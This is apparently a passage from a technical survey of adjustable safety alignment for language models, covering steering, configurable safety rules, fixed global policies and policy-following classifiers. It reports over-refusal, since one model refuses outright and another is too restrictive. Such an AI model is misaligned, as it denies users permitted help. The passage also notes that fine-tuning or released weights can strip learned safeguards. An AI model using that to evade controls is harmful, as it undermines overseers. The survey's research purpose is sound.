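3. Otherwise, the guide processes the request with a safety prompt, and separately processes the text written so far. The difference between the two activations is the safety direction.
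4. The method multiplies this direction by W, adds the result to the specialised model's activations for 50 tokens, then lets the model finish alone.

CREST takes only the steering direction from the healthy model. It still uses the specialised model's own activations to determine whether to steer, so it may never switch on if fine-tuning has blurred the difference between safe and unsafe responses. The matrix W is another weak point, because the activations have thousands of dimensions and 100 prompts can fit W only along the directions in which those prompts differ.

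With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the guide, CREST reduced the share of a coding model's responses with insecure code from 18% to 14%, or about 14 fewer out of 351. It raised the share of safe responses from a maths model from 92% to 96%, one point above the best rival method, and left a medical model's at 99%. These models had little safety to regain, and Gan and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Steering changed scores on the models' own tasks by at most a point and took 1.3 times as long as ordinary decoding. But even without steering, the coding model solved only 22.8% of HumanEval problems, compared with over 80% in the earlier comparison of DPO and BoNBoN. The test setup probably missed most correct solutions, so these scores are weak evidence that steering preserves skill.

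Each method depends on the people running the specialised model wanting to use it. This division therefore suits a hospital or bank that specialises a model and serves it to its own staff, but it does nothing about a specialised model that others download and run by itself.

### Training a model to follow changing rules

A developer can also train a model to follow safety rules in general and supply the specific rules at inference time. In controllable safety alignment (CoSA), the system prompt includes a "safety config" that describes what the model may and may not write. One config for a game studio allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

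Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows such configs poorly without further training. It is too restrictive, and adding worked examples to the prompt soon stops helping. The training method, CoSAlign, teaches it that the right answer depends on the config:

1. Sort risky content into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Allowing or forbidding each one gives 256 combinations, and ten wordings of each give 2,560 configs.
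2. Pair each training request with several configs, including ones that allow it and ones that don't.
3. Generate a range of responses, using GPT-4o and a version of it with its safety training removed.
4. Give each response a small penalty for every allowed risk it contains, a medium one for failing to address the request, and a large one for every forbidden risk.
5. Fine-tune on low-penalty responses, then run DPO on pairs of better and worse ones.

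Suppose the penalties are 0.1, 1 and 3, and the request is for a violent scene. If the config allows violence, writing the scene gets a penalty of 0.1 and refusing gets 1, so writing it is preferred. If the config forbids violence, writing the scene gets a penalty of 3, so refusing is preferred. Because the preference reverses with the config, the model can only reduce its loss by taking the config into account.

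Zhang and colleagues score each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, make the score negative if the answer breaks the config, and average the results. The table gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under configs involving weapons, drugs and sexual content, which they left out of training.

| Method | Score | Helpful and within the rules (%) | Helpful but breaking the rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
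| Config in the prompt | 0.091 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| Config and five examples | 0.141 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| CoSAlign, supervised step only | 0.189 | 40.4 | 15.8 |
| CoSAlign, with DPO | 0.293 | 42.8 | 8.0 |

Training nearly tripled both the helpful answers that obeyed unfamiliar rules and the helpful answers that broke them. In the score, one useful answer cancels out one forbidden answer, which is reasonable for swearing in a video game but not for weapons. On a separate set of 200 prompts written by specialists, human raters found the same 8% violation rate, with 77% of answers helpful and within the rules. Scores on general ability fell by about a point on average.

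A model that follows any config will also follow a bad one, so Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised customers submit configs, that the provider review and edit them, and that end users never be able to change them. Releasing the model's weights would defeat these precautions, because the provider would no longer control the model.

### Combining fixed and adjustable rules

In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to prevent customers from changing some rules. Their model, PACT, first checks each request against a global policy trained into its weights, which covers risks such as child safety and violent extremism. If it finds such a risk, it refuses or redirects the user and ignores the customer's policy. Otherwise, it reads the customer's policy, which assigns each category of request one of three actions: comply, guide or reject.

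PACT is a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on about 573,000 examples. Under the global policy alone, its share of safe responses averaged 95.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B. gpt-oss-120b reached 97.6%, but its helpfulness on two of the benchmarks was close to zero because it tends to refuse outright where PACT offers constructive advice.

Si and colleagues overstate the case when they call the global policy "non-overridable". The protection consists of training examples in which a customer's policy permits a forbidden category and the model rejects the request anyway. Later fine-tuning could weaken this learned behaviour, as it could any other. Still, of the designs here, this one fits the original argument best, since it trains in what must always hold and leaves the rest to a prompt.

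### Classifiers that read a policy

The adjustable rules can also be put in a separate classifier that checks requests and responses. Most such classifiers learn a fixed list of categories. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) allows the list and the sensitivity threshold to be changed with every call, while gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a whole policy in ordinary language and reasons about it before answering.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under all of them. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it came from, so training improves a model's ability to apply policies. The larger GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 43.2%, and an internal OpenAI model scored 52.2%.

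Keeping a policy adjustable can reduce accuracy. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about a policy takes too much time and computation to apply to everything on a platform. Its own systems use small, fast classifiers to choose which content to examine more closely. Even so, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

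Long policies with exceptions remain difficult for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,000 conversations, asking which rules of an accompanying policy each conversation broke. The policies averaged about 21 rules. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules modified others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. This measure is strict. If errors were independent, a model that judged each of 21 rules correctly 97% of the time would get the whole set right only about 53% of the time. By the same calculation, 12.9% would correspond to about 90% accuracy per rule, which is still poor for a compliance system.

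The invented concepts matter because a model may seem to follow a policy when it is relying on what it learned in training about harmful content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) checks for this by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct decision reverses. A developer could run the same check on text before trusting a classifier with an unusual rule.

A reward model can also take rules as input. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed violations and false alarms) of 94.6% on the specialists' prompts from CoSA, but only 75.8% on DynaBench, another test of custom rules. With such a model, best-of-N could follow a new policy without needing even a new reward model.

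### Mixing objectives with adjustable weights

Some preferences are a matter of degree, and for these a dial may work better than a written rule. Multi-objective decoding works like GenARM's weighted guides, but with a tuned copy of the model for each objective. With two objectives and a weight w between 0 and 1 that the user sets, the rule is

combined = tuned₁^w × tuned₂^(1−w) ÷ total

If both copies reached their RLHF targets from the same reference model with the same β, this equals the target for the reward w × r₁ + (1 − w) × r₂. Changing w therefore approximates retraining on a different mixture of rewards.

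Suppose a copy of the model tuned for helpfulness gives a frank answer a probability of 80% and a cautious one 20%, while a copy tuned for harmlessness gives them 30% and 70%. Combining the two copies with equal weights gives the frank answer a probability of 57%. Lowering the weight on helpfulness to 0.2 reduces that to 40%.

The user can only choose among objectives that somebody has already trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that decoding with custom rewards needs a new reward function for every new objective, which prevents quick adaptation to a new safety config. Adjusting the weight for helpfulness can't express a rule like "blood, but no severed limbs". Each copy of the model also adds a forward pass for every token. A developer who lets users adjust the weight for harmlessness should fix a minimum so that they can't set it to zero.

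### OpenAI's own division

OpenAI uses both approaches. It uses deliberative alignment to train its general safety specification into its reasoning models, and it trains gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the second approach when the subject is nuanced, when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed. The choice therefore depends on how much labelled data a developer has and how often the rules change.

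Training also determines whose instructions the model follows when they conflict. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on conflicting messages so that it follows the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. This lets the company running the model and the developer building on it each set guardrails at their own level. But whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system message, so they, not OpenAI, have the highest level of control.
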